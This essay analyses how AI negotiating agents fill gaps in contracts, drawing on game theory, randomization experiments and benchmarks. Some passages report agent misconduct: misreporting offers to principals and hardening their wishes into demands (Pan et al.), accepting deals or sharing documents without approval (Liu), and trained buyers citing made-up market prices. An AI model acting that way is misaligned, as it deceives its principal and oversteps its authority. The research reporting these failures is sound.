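A person or a simple program could exploit a known default even if an untrained language model couldn't. A developer could also train an opponent on complete negotiations. Cosentino and colleagues suggest this training to fix poor bargaining, but it would help a counterparty just as much. The opponents in *Profit is the Red Team* improved greatly through search alone, but they used deception, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from prediction.

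The choice of informed counterparty thus largely determines what losses the test can detect. The catering agents, which omitted contingency clauses with no apparent plan to profit from the omission, would probably be poor dealers even if given an accurate description of the delegate's default. With one as the informed dealer, the measured loss from predictability could be zero in a sale where a competent person would have made $500.

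## Would randomizing the defaults help?

A dealer can plan around a delegate's default only if the default is fixed. If the bakery's delegate settled repair bills at random, sometimes splitting them and sometimes insisting on full payment, the dealer could study the model for months and still not know which to expect.

A mixed strategy picks among actions at random with set probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each throw with a probability of one third breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows the probabilities, as long as the opponent can't predict the next throw.

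Nobody appears to have tested randomized defaults in negotiations over missing terms. The case for them rests on calculation and on experiments with simpler games.

### How often the delegate must insist

With the less reliable oven, leaving repairs out of the contract saves the dealer $500 if the delegate later splits the bill and costs it $600 if the delegate insists. If the delegate insists with probability *r*, the dealer's expected gain from the omission is

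500(1 − *r*) − 600*r* = 500 − 1,100*r*.

The dealer expects to lose money by not mentioning repairs when *r* is above 5/11, or about 45%. At 50%, the expected loss is $50, so the dealer brings up repairs and the bakery gets its clause. The delegate then rarely has to draw at random, because the contract already specifies who pays for repairs.

The threshold depends on how much the dealer loses when the delegate insists. If the omission gains the dealer *G* when the delegate splits and costs it *L* when the delegate insists, *r* must exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*) for the omission to lose money on average. Doubling the $2,400 penalty raises *L* to $1,200 and lowers the threshold to 29%. Without any penalty, *L* is zero, and no value of *r* makes the omission lose money on average.

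A delegate that insisted every time would deter the dealer at least as well as one that randomized. One reason to randomize anyway is that a dealer who honestly forgot about repairs would face the same $2,400 demand as one who left them out on purpose. Some dealers might also refuse to sell to bakeries whose delegates always insist. Insisting half the time still deters deliberate omissions but makes only half as many of these demands.

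Language models' existing randomness is unlikely to produce the right odds. If a delegate happens to split the bill 80% of the time and insist the other 20%, the dealer still gains $280 per sale by leaving repairs out.

### When the dealer can try again

Suppose the delegate insists with probability *r* = 5/11 and makes a new draw in each conversation. If the dealer can discover the result before committing, perhaps by asking about a breakdown in some other appliance, it can start over whenever the draw is "insist". The chance of drawing "insist" three times in a row is (5/11)³, or about 9%. In the other 91% of cases, the dealer finds a delegate that will split and signs a contract without a repair clause. If all three draws are "insist", the dealer raises repairs and loses nothing. Its average gain is about $453, almost as much as against a delegate that always splits. A higher *r* only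 slows the dealer down. Even at 90%, the dealer has a 27% chance of getting a "split" draw within three tries.

If the delegate draws once per counterparty, the dealer gains nothing from a second or third try, because every conversation gives the same result. But a dealer that can see the draw still has a 6/11 chance of finding "split", for an average gain of $273. The delegate therefore also has to hide the draw. The dealer must then choose without knowing the result, and its expected gain goes back to 500 − 1,100*r*, which is zero at the threshold.

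Hiding the draw isn't enough by itself either. The dealer could leave repairs out of the agreement, wait for the oven to fail, and keep calling until it reached a delegate that agreed to split the repair cost. With three calls, leaving repairs out would gain the dealer about $397 on average. Making a single draw binding prevents this. Software could compute the result from a secret key and the dealer's identity, but only once someone has to pay for a repair.

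The delegate should keep each draw only until it has settled the bill. Otherwise, a dealer that has seen the delegate split once could save $500 on each later sale to the same bakery.

### What a random price limit costs

Randomizing is riskier when it could make the principal lose the deal. Suppose a buyer values an oven at $10,000 and the seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the seller knows the buyer's agent will accept any price up to $9,000, the seller will ask for exactly that, and the buyer will gain $1,000.

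Now let the delegate draw its limit at random, with every value between $8,000 and $10,000 equally likely. The seller knows the range but not the draw. A price *p* within the range succeeds with probability (10,000 − *p*)/2,000, so a seller whose cost is *c* expects a profit of

(*p* − *c*)(10,000 − *p*)/2,000.

A seller whose cost *c* is $6,000 or more does best by asking for (10,000 + *c*)/2. A seller with a cost of $6,000 asks for $8,000, which the delegate always accepts, and the buyer's gain doubles to $2,000. A seller with a cost of $8,500 asks for $9,250, which the delegate accepts only 37.5% of the time, and the buyer's expected gain falls to 0.375 × $750, or about $281. The other 62.5% of the time, the deal fails, although both sides would have gained from a sale at $9,000.

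Among sellers who could have met the fixed limit, the random limit is better for the buyer only when the seller's cost is below about $7,170. With the seller whose cost is $6,000, a fixed limit of $8,000 would have gained the buyer just as much, so the benefit doesn't come from randomness itself. The random limit is a compromise for a buyer who doesn't know the seller's cost and so can't tell which fixed limit would be too high or too low.

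A randomized limit also loses its advantage if the seller can make several offers. A seller with a cost of $6,000 can start at $10,000 and come down in steps of $125 until the delegate accepts. The buyer then gains just over $1,000 on average, about the same as with the fixed limit.

A delegate can instead keep its limit fixed and add noise to its offers, to make the limit harder for the dealer to work out. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, tested this in 3,000 simulated negotiations that used no language models. The agent conceded along a set path toward its limit, with random changes that were large in early rounds and small in later ones. With noise, the share of negotiations in which statistical programs inferred the limit from the offers, to within 5% of the possible range, fell from about 82–83% to 33–40%. The share that ended in a deal also fell,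 from 97.0% to 90.4%.

The noise also raised the agreed price from 89.0% of the agent's limit to 90.8%, and to 95.4% at the highest setting. Rani counts this as an improvement, but a buyer whose limit is a budget pays more. The programs only watched the offers, whereas a dealer could make offers to probe for the limit. Rani warns that an observer who links several negotiations by the same agent may recover the limit despite the noise.

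### Do language models randomize when they should?

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six language models in a game where an opponent can exploit any predictable choice. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row wants to match Column's choice, pairing Top with Left or Bottom with Right, and Column wants to avoid a match. One version has the following payoffs.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
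|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $800, Column $100 | Row $100, Column $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $100, Column $200 | Row $200, Column $100 |

Row should play Top half the time whether its prize is $200, $400 or $800, even though the $800 prize makes Top look attractive. If Row plays Top more than half the time, Column does better by always playing Right, and Row then gets only $100 whenever it plays Top. If Row favors Bottom, Column does better with Left. Only an even mix gives Column nothing to exploit, so Row's equilibrium depends on Column's payoffs. Raising the prize instead lowers Column's equilibrium probability of playing Left, from 1/2 to 1/4 and then 1/8.

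Foster tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). Each model played both roles at all three prize levels, and again with every payoff divided or multiplied by ten. Foster used 12 versions of each prompt, varying the letters that stood for the actions and the order of the actions. Every decision took place in a new conversation about a single round against "another participant". The prompts didn't mention equilibrium or tell the model to randomize, and no money changed hands.

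When they reasoned before answering, all six models played Top in 95% to 99.7% of rounds with the largest prize. People had made nearly the same mistake in the 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt from which Foster took the game, where 96% of subjects in Row's position chose Top.

With the $200 prize, Gemma 4 picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 rounds, and the other models nearly always did too. The models appeared to do much better, playing Top about half the time, only because the results were averaged over prompts that listed the actions in different orders. In a negotiation, the dealer often writes the list of options, so it might be able to steer a delegate with this habit by putting its preferred option first.

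Foster read samples of the models' reasoning and found that Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku worked out an equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action, so the mistakes didn't come from ignorance of game theory. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same failure in twelve less familiar games, generated at random, where only a mixed strategy is an equilibrium. None of the models it tested came close to the right mix.

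Foster also measured how often two copies of a model made the same choice given the same prompt. For Row with the largest prize, they agreed in 90% to 99% of pairs, compared with 50% in equilibrium. A dealer who has rehearsed with one copy would therefore have a good idea of what another will do under a similar prompt.

### Stating the odds or raising the temperature

The bakery owner could try writing the odds into her mandate. To test whether models can follow such an instruction, Foster removed the opponent and told them how often to pick each of two letters. When the odds were unequal, the three commercial models picked the less likely letter in 6 of 2,880 decisions, compared with the roughly 500 expected if they had followed the instructions.

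This could go badly wrong in the oven case, where the threshold is just below one half. An owner who wanted to deter dealers with as few demands as possible might tell her delegate to insist on full payment 46% of the time. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a probability of 45%, and it did so in 2 of 100 attempts. If the delegate insisted that rarely, a dealer who left repairs out would gain about $478 a sale.

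Letting the model see its earlier choices doesn't fix this. When Foster asked for even odds and supplied a record of past choices, five of the six models chose each letter about half the time, but only by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. An opponent could predict each choice from the last one. A delegate that remembered splitting the previous bill might likewise insist on the next one because insisting was "due".

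Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, may not make its choices random enough. At each step, the model scores every possible next word or word fragment. At temperature *T*, if two options differ in score by Δ, the model picks the higher-scoring one exp(Δ/*T*) times as often as the other. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found gaps of more than 14 on some prompts that asked GPT-4o for a random choice. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes one answer more than a million times as likely as the other. A 70/30 split would need a temperature near 17, but the highest that users can set is 2. Yang and Zhang raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum of 2, and its choices hardly changed.

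Where temperature does affect choices, its effect is unrelated to the odds the game requires. Higher settings tend to push choices toward one half. In Foster's game with the largest prize, Gemma 4 should have played Left 12.5% of the time as Column, but raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 moved it further from equilibrium, from 28.1% to 31.7%. Temperature also affects the rest of the output, including whether the model follows instructions. At a temperature of 2, about 13% of Gemma 4's answers in the game were unusable. If a bakery raised the temperature to make its repair settlements unpredictable, its agent's reading of the dealer's price could become unpredictable too.

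Training models to follow instructions seems to make this problem worse. Jang and colleagues found that models in all three families they compared were worse at producing stated odds after this training than before it. But further training might fix the problem. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on artificial examples made 12 models better at choosing randomly, including with kinds of odds they had not practiced.

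A longer prompt may be enough to make some models choose randomly. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string and then calculate a choice from it, for example by adding up the character codes, dividing by the number of options and taking the remainder. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came close to the accuracy of an ordinary random number generator. The method also roughly broke even at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns, even though the programs had access to every earlier move.

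This seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' finding that leading GPT-4o through a sampling procedure barely helped. But their procedure had the model make up a random number, and when asked for one between 1 and 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of attempts. A long string is less affected by a model's preference for any one value. The string method still requires reliable arithmetic, and Misaki and Akiba warn that small models may fail at it.

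### Giving the model a random number

Software outside the model can supply the randomness instead. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that models are much more reliable when they convert a supplied random number into a choice than when they sample directly. Foster gave the six models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether and how to use it. When the prompt stated the odds, all six then matched them about as closely as truly random choices would.

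The models did less well in the game because they had to choose the odds themselves. Each cell below gives the result without the tool and then with it. The first two columns show Row's play with the largest prize, and the last averages over both roles and all prizes. To estimate what an opponent could gain, Foster picked the best reply to half of a model's answers and scored it against the other half.

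| Model | Played Top (equilibrium 50%) | Two copies agreed (equilibrium 50%) | Opponent's gain over its equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0%, 55.0% | 90%, 52% | 25.8%, −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5%, 58.3% | 95%, 52% | 23.6%, 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9%, 78.1% | 98%, 66% | 15.9%, 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7%, 99.0% | 99%, 98% | 24.1%, 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4%, 73.7% | 99%, 61% | 21.5%, 3.9% |
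| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9%, 52.8% | 94%, 50% | 56.2%, 13.7% |

The random-number tool reduced the opponent's gain for every model, but four models remained measurably exploitable. Gemma 4 requested a random number in 98% of decisions with the smallest prize but only 7% with the larger two. Nemotron used the tool in most decisions but often with the wrong odds. For example, as Column with the largest prize, it played Left 31% of the time instead of the correct 12.5%.

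The remaining gain against Haiku and Luna could be due to chance. But the commercial models had smaller samples, so this doesn't prove they were safe. An opponent who knew their habits completely might still have gained up to 14% against Haiku and 18.5% against Luna.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) also found that models that can randomize don't always choose to. Explicit instructions moved stronger models toward random play, but they stopped randomizing against weak opponents in order to exploit those opponents' patterns. That can be a good decision, but a dealer might exploit it by appearing weak at first.

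Foster recommends prescribing the odds and supplying the tool when the right odds are known. This advice suits the oven case because any probability of insisting above 5/11 works, so a target of 60% leaves room for error. The provider could also have separate software make the draw instead of the language model. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system in which such software sets every number and the language model only writes the messages.

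The delegate still has to carry out whatever it draws. If it draws "insist" 60% of the time but lets the dealer talk it out of a third of those demands, it insists only 40% of the time. The dealer then makes $60 a sale by leaving repairs out.

This evidence comes from one-round games and choices between letters. Foster calculated what opponents could gain but didn't have any learn to exploit the models, and leaves open whether the same habits persist in other settings. The experiment gives good reason to put the dice outside the model, but it doesn't show how much money they would save a bakery. Dice might be unnecessary if delegates already vary enough from bakery to bakery in how they treat repairs.

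### Who answers for a bad draw?

Suppose two bakeries use agents from the same provider and buy ovens from a dealer who left repairs out of both contracts. Both ovens fail, and each repair costs $4,000. One agent randomly draws "insist", and its bakery's owner pays nothing. The other draws "split", and its bakery's owner pays $2,000. The second owner will want to know why her agent didn't ask for what the other bakery got.

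The provider can answer that its policy makes most dealers put repairs in the contract, so she was less likely to face the bill. That defense is fair if she knew about the policy and accepted it before the sale. Liu's list of an agent's duties includes candor, which seems to require telling her the odds. Telling her doesn't weaken the policy, because dealers have to know the odds for the policy to deter them.

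She also needs a way to check that chance decided the matter, because a "split" draw looks the same to her as a delegate that gave in to the dealer. Foster generated each random number from a stored master seed and a label for the decision, so that an audit could later reproduce every draw. A provider could keep similar records and show them to the owner once the delegate has settled the bill. A random string that the model wrote itself would be weaker evidence, because she could repeat the calculation but couldn't tell whether the model had picked the string to reach a particular answer.

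The owner might ask for the right to overrule a bad draw. With repair bills, this barely weakens the policy's deterrent effect. She would mostly overrule "split", and a dealer who expected that would have even more reason to bring up repairs before signing.

The same right would defeat the purpose of random price limits. Suppose her delegate draws a limit of $8,200 and rejects an oven at $9,250. She values the oven at $10,000, so she would rather step in and buy it than lose a $750 gain. But a seller who expects this can ignore the delegate's limit and ask for almost $10,000. A random price limit works only if she agrees beforehand to lose some deals she would have wanted. With the $8,500 seller, she would lose the deal more than six times in ten.

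## Would defaults fitted to each principal help?

If an owner's agent splits a repair bill with her dealer because of a random draw, she may wish it had insisted. She has less to complain about if it split the bill because she would rather share the cost than quarrel with the dealer. A principal-specific default, which is a gap-filling rule fitted to one principal's preferences, could help her in two ways.

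A default fitted to the baker can get her a better result when the contract leaves a gap. Suppose the oven contract gives a delivery date but no time, and the dealer can deliver at six in the morning or four in the afternoon at the same cost. An agent that knows she bakes until noon will ask for the afternoon. She benefits even if the dealer foresaw the request, because the dealer can't profit from knowing it in advance.

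Fitted defaults can also make a stranger's agent harder to predict, since owners want different things. This works even if the agents misjudge what their owners want, as long as they differ in ways the dealer can't see.

A default that suits the owner when the contract doesn't cover repairs may encourage the dealer to leave them out. In the example with the less reliable oven, insisting leaves the bakery $4,400 better off after a breakdown than splitting the repair bill, because the bakery saves its $2,000 share and collects the $2,400 penalty. Suppose an owner relies on this dealer to service all her equipment and would count a quarrel as a $6,000 loss. Once the oven has failed, she would rather split the bill. But a dealer who knows that will leave repairs out of the contract, which costs her $500 on average.

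She might do better with a delegate that dealers expect to insist on the repair clause, as long as she couldn't call the delegate off after a breakdown. Dealers would then offer the clause, and she would quarrel only with those who had honestly forgotten it. A forgotten clause would cost her $900 on average, so the insisting delegate is better for her unless more than five in nine dealers forget.

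### Variety without dice

In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi showed that players with definite reasons for their actions can appear to an opponent to be choosing at random, a result game theorists call purification. He gave every player small private variations in payoffs. Each player then has a clear best action, but an opponent who can't see the variations faces nearly the same odds as in a mixed-strategy equilibrium. The match gets closer as the variations get smaller.

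In the oven case, owners differ in how much they mind a quarrel. Those who would count it as a loss of less than $4,400 want to insist, and the rest want to split. If these losses are spread evenly between zero and $8,000, 55% of owners want to insist. That is above the 5/11 threshold, so a dealer who leaves repairs out of a contract with an unknown bakery loses $105 on average. The dealer does better to raise repairs with everyone, so even owners who dread quarrels get the clause, although no agent chooses at random.

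Nothing guarantees that enough owners will want to insist. In Harsanyi's games, each player's choice depends on what the opponent is likely to do, which helps determine what proportion of players make each choice. A bakery owner decides what to do about the bill after the dealer has left repairs out, so her choice depends only on how she feels about a quarrel. If the losses ranged up to $10,000 instead of $8,000, only 44% of owners would want to insist, and the dealer would gain $16 a sale by leaving repairs out.

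### Do owners' differences reach their agents?

Purification works only if agents with different owners behave differently. Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra tested something close to this in *Agentic Interactions*. Participants wrote one "strategic playbook" for an agent bargaining to buy a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent bargaining to sell it. If bargaining failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000. Participants could test their playbooks in simulations as often as they liked, and they earned a bonus that rose with their agents' gains. Numerical summaries of the prompts' wording explained 63% of the variation in outcomes, while better models made little difference.

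The researchers gave all the participants the same goal, to make as much money as possible, so that differences in taste would not affect the outcomes. The variation therefore suggests that a dealer would find a stranger's agent hard to predict, but it doesn't show that agents fill gaps the way their owners would like.

A much larger experiment also found that prompts matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition whose entrants wrote prompts for agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini at a low temperature, so they differed mainly in their prompts. A language model rated each prompt for warmth, meaning how far the prompt told the agent to be friendly and sympathetic.

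Agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often, but they claimed less of the value in the deals they made, while agents with more dominant prompts claimed more. Some of the warm agents' shortfall may come from difficult negotiations in which a colder agent would have got no deal. The entrants also chose their own prompts, so warm and cold prompts may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully people wrote them.

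In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions had little measurable effect on prices. One possible reason is that Anthropic turned each employee's interview into a custom prompt, whereas entrants in the other two experiments wrote and tuned their own. A standard interview might give agents more information about their owners but make the agents bargain more alike. That is only a guess. Liang and Xu greatly changed the division of profit by varying how patient the prompt told an agent to be, so a prompt can matter a lot when it changes what the agent stands to gain. None of these experiments measured how agents handle a missing term.

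### What gives an owner away

The owner who dreads quarrels is safe only as long as the dealer can't tell her from other customers. Suppose half of all customers are single shops, of which 30% want to insist, and half are chains, of which 80% do. The overall share is still 55%. But a dealer who can see a customer's size will bring up repairs with the chains and leave them out with the single shops, gaining $170 on each sale to a single shop.

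An agent's tone could reveal something about its owner as well. In the competition, warmth and dominance in a prompt also affected how the agent wrote to its counterparts. A dealer who receives a friendly opening message might therefore guess that the agent will settle for less. The competition didn't test whether a friendly agent also splits repair bills.

Public information about the owner may also help a counterparty predict how her agent will negotiate. In the car negotiations, the prompt writers' characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, though a figure like this usually overstates how well the same traits would predict the agents of new people. The wording of the prompts explained far more, but a counterparty normally can't see it. Keeping the prompt private may therefore protect an owner better than keeping her identity private.

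A dealer can still learn a fitted default from past deals. If the bakery's delegate splits one repair bill because its owner prefers to, the dealer can expect the same next time. The delegate could redraw a random default after every bill, but the owner's dislike of quarrels stays the same. Fitted defaults therefore protect her less against the regular supplier whose goodwill she wanted to keep than against dealers she has never met.

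### A precedent in contract law

Legal scholars have also considered fitting defaults to individuals, though for other reasons. When a contract leaves something out, the law usually supplies the same term for everyone. In a 2014 article, Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz proposed using data about people's traits and past behavior to give each person the term they would probably have chosen. After some people had made careful choices, the law would assign similar terms to others who resembled them. Porat and Strahilevitz applied the idea to inheritance, among other areas. The law divides the estate of anyone who dies without a will by a standard formula, although people who write wills divide their property in different ways.

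With negotiating agents, it would do little harm if people changed their behavior to qualify for a better default, though this is a common objection to fitted defaults. A bakery owner might act more quarrelsome than she is, for example, but a reputation for insisting on the clause makes dealers offer it.

Another objection is that personalization removes cross-subsidies. Under a uniform rule, some people benefit from terms that suit others better. Conciliatory bakery owners would likewise lose the repair clause once dealers could sort customers by type.

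Both kinds of default raise problems of error and privacy. A court or an agent that guesses someone's preferences from their traits will sometimes guess wrong, and it may rely on traits such as sex that many people think should not affect a person's rights. It also has to collect data about that person.

The comparison fails because the two kinds of default differ in who needs to know them. A legal default binds both parties, so both must be able to find out what it is to price the contract. A delegate's default is only the position that one side will take, and the bakery may be better off if the dealer doesn't know it. A personalized legal rule that the dealer couldn't discover would be unfair to the dealer, but no one expects a buyer to announce how hard she will argue over a bill.

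### Finding out what the principal wants

The provider could interview each principal beforehand. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to favor this. The study ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games. Some agents received a written description of their principal's preferences. Others had to ask about them in conversation with a simulated principal, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who talked with the agent at the start, answered questions later and approved the final deal.

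Agents with a principal to consult earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7.0% when the principal took part in the opening conversation but then gave only passive replies, such as "I'll leave it to you", and it disappeared when the principal was passive throughout.

But better knowledge of the principal can't explain the gain, because the agents with no principal to talk to already had the full preferences in their prompts. The gain was largest in haggling over a single price (35.8%). It was absent in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently, though knowing the principal's priorities should matter most in those games. Agents with a principal also made smaller concessions in six of the seven games. The conversation therefore seems to have made them tougher rather than better informed. A bakery owner might not coach her agent as well as GPT-5.6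 Terra did.

An interview can't cover every gap, for the same reason that a mandate can't. Its questions have to be about general attitudes, such as whether the owner values a supplier's goodwill above money. Such attitudes carry over to gaps that nobody foresaw, but they are also the easiest for a dealer to infer from the owner's tone and reputation.

After the chats in Project Swap, agents ranked two books as their principals did 61% of the time. If an interview about quarrels were equally accurate, 61% of bakeries would get the default they wanted, hardly more than the 55% that would get it if every delegate insisted. However, about 51% of the delegates would still insist, which is enough to deter a dealer who couldn't tell which ones would.

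An agent could instead learn from past decisions, such as how the owner settled earlier bills. That takes less of her time and shows what she did rather than what she says she would do. But a bakery that buys an oven every ten years leaves few examples, and the owner may have split an old bill only because she was short of time. The dealer in those deals also has a record of them and could draw the same conclusions. These points come from reasoning, not from an experiment.

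Preferences also change. In Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a simulated principal sometimes raised the minimum the agent could accept partway through the negotiation. Of the agreements reached after such a change, 13% met only the old minimum. If agents miss a change their principal announces, they will probably also miss one they have to infer.

The delegate could also wait and ask the owner when a gap appears. That works for unforeseen matters if the delegate notices the gap, but the catering agents gave no sign of noticing theirs. In Liu's benchmark, the prompt specified what required approval, yet models accepted a deal or shared a protected document without approval in 2% to 23% of episodes.

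The question also has to be accurate. Pan and colleagues found that agents misreported the negotiation to their principal in about 13% of runs, for instance by giving the wrong figure for the other side's offer or leaving out an important alternative. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents also turned flexible wishes into fixed demands in 17% of runs with a principal, compared with 3% without one. One principal called a figure a target, not a minimum, but the agent told the counterparty it was non-negotiable. An owner who said she would prefer not to split bills might find that her agent had threatened to cancel an order over it.

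Owners may prefer agents that consult them, even when agents that can act alone would help them more. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an advisor that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and one with a delegate that could act alone. The same model powered all three, and players could decline its help on any turn. Forty-four percent of players liked the advisor best and 19% the delegate, but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. Players often changed or ignored good suggestions from the advisor and coach.

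This is a reason not to make the owner approve every offer. It is weaker evidence about asking her to fill a gap, because the chip game assigned each player's values and left the model little to discover about their own wishes. A bakery owner knows things her agent doesn't, such as how she feels about a quarrel. The higher total is also a poor guide to what one owner would gain, because players without assistance gained 21.6% more when others used the delegate, while the evidence of gains for the people who delegated was only suggestive.

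### An agent that knows more can reveal more

Fitting a default to a principal means telling the agent something that a counterparty would like to know. Liu's benchmark measures how much an agent loses by revealing one such secret, the principal's limit. It contains 1,764 scenarios, such as refunds, medical bills and private sales, and scores each agreement from 0, a deal exactly at the limit, to 1, the best that a faithful agent could get. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence to its messages that stated the limit, its average fell to zero.

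Part of that result follows from the simulation's design, in which the counterparty offers exactly the disclosed limit and then refuses to move. Liu describes this as harsher than how today's language models behave, but a human dealer might be that harsh.

Disclosure was common. Across 17 models with downloadable weights, agents revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, and revealed weaknesses such as a deadline or a lack of alternatives in up to 13%. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Liu didn't test the largest commercial models and turned off extended reasoning where a model offered it, so the leading systems may do better. But the benchmark counts only explicit statements, so it misses anything a dealer could infer from the pattern of offers.

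Telling the agent to be discreet may not be enough. On the one model Liu used to test remedies, a checklist of duties in the prompt did not significantly improve results. A software check for unauthorized agreements prevented nearly all of them but left disclosures unchanged, because it didn't examine the messages.

For repairs, the provider can avoid much of this risk by storing the owner's answer where the negotiating agent can't read it until an oven fails. The agent then can't reveal the answer to the dealer in January, because it won't learn it until September. This doesn't work for a preference the agent needs during the talks, such as the price limit, and it doesn't stop the dealer from inferring preferences from the size of the bakery.

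### Who can write good instructions?

Fitted defaults help most if owners can express what they want. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own goals "machine fluency". They report that this ability varied widely and that the characteristics of the people writing the instructions predicted it. They warn that it could become a new source of economic inequality.

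The competition also suggests that good instructions aren't obvious. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that cold agents tended to do worse, although many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. The prompt that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations told its agent to work through roles, priorities, price ranges and the other side's likely interests before making an offer, and to keep that analysis hidden. Few bakery owners would write such a prompt, but large firms can hire people to write their instructions. MIT Sloan (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among the companies that already use agents in supplier deals.

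Even a well-instructed agent may not do what its owner wants. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

Unequal skill also weakens the protection that owners give one another. Suppose 55% of owners want to insist, but only 70% of owners, whatever they want, manage to instruct their agents successfully. The other agents fall back on the model's trained default of splitting. Then only 38.5% of agents insist, and a dealer gains about $76 a sale by leaving repairs out. To keep the share of insisting agents above 5/11, about 83% of owners would have to instruct their agents successfully. If the model's default were to insist instead, 68.5% of agents would insist, and the owners who wrote nothing would make the others safer.

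## Can training, fixed limits or marketplace rules remove the weakness?

Bakery owners who write poor instructions depend on what their provider's model does by default, so the provider could protect them by training the model to bargain better. The provider could also add software that enforces fixed limits, or a marketplace could restrict what both sides may do. After any of these changes, a delegate would still behave predictably and a dealer could still study it. The remedies help if they leave the dealer little to gain from what it learns.

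### Training a tougher delegate

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreeable habits of a good assistant make a negotiating agent predictable and exploitable. SocialRL, the paper's method from Microsoft Research, rewards a model for what its principal gets out of a deal. The researchers applied it to a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters in six settings: two involved dividing goods, two haggling over a price, one negotiating a job offer and one scheduling a meeting.

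The model received a single score between 0 and 1 at the end of each negotiation, and training made the choices that led to high scores more likely. For a buyer haggling over a price *p*, the score was

(*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*) / (*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*ₘᵢₙ).

In one price setting, the range ran from the seller's reservation price to the buyer's. If the dealer would accept $16,000 for an oven and the bakery would pay $20,000, a price of $18,000 would score 0.5 and $17,000 would score 0.75. The model couldn't learn to open low from scores alone, because it almost never did so. Hua and colleagues therefore had it imitate example negotiations before rewarding results in the price settings.

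In negotiations based on Craigslist listings, buyers opened below their own target price 3% of the time before training and 78% afterwards. In one case, the seller listed an item at $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained buyer opened at $150, rejected $250 and paid $190. Before training, 53% of the buyer's messages also named its target price. Imitation alone cut that to 1%.

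But the buyer also learned to cite market prices it had no information about, which Hua and colleagues count as a limitation. A bakery might not want an agent that makes up rival quotes. The bluff would also stop working on any dealer who had already heard it from another copy of the model.

Across the six settings, the untrained model averaged 0.389, and a single model trained in all of them averaged 0.627. The trained model was about level with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, three much larger OpenAI models that scored between 0.613 and 0.625, but below GPT-5.5 (0.708). These averages depend on how hard the opponents bargained. In the price setting that used both sides' reservation prices, GPT-5.5 scored 0.985, so the sellers must have accepted prices close to the lowest they would take. A dealer who had prepared for the negotiation probably wouldn't concede that much.

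Training carried over best between similar settings. A model trained on Craigslist haggling improved from 0.174 to 0.491 in the other price setting, roughly half of what direct training achieved there. Training on job offers helped in four of the other five settings, but by about 0.07 at most. Training on scheduling lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167. The order of training also mattered. Training on the same six settings in an unfavorable order produced an average of only 0.562. A provider therefore can't assume that training an agent to haggle over ovens will make it better at negotiating repair clauses.

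In all six settings, the agents knew every term they had to settle, and their score depended only on the agreement, not on later events. To teach a delegate to raise repairs, a developer could simulate the year after the sale, let some ovens break down, and subtract the repair bills from the score. Hua and colleagues did not try this.

### Why a retrained delegate can still be studied

Once training ends, the new policy is as fixed as the old one. Hua and colleagues report the trained Craigslist buyer's average offers relative to its target and the listing price. For the $275 item, the averages imply offers of about $111, $161, $194 and $210. A seller who would accept $190 might take the third offer, but one who had rehearsed would know that refusing again usually raises the offer by about $16. Individual negotiations vary, as the $150 opening shows, so the seller would have to rehearse to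 learn how reliable the pattern is.

The scoring rule may itself create a habit that sellers can exploit. On Craigslist listings, the score reached its maximum at the buyer's target, so paying $190 scored no higher than paying $209. The model therefore had no reason to hold out for a price below the target. A seller who could estimate the target might insist on it, even if the buyer would have paid less to a seller who couldn't.

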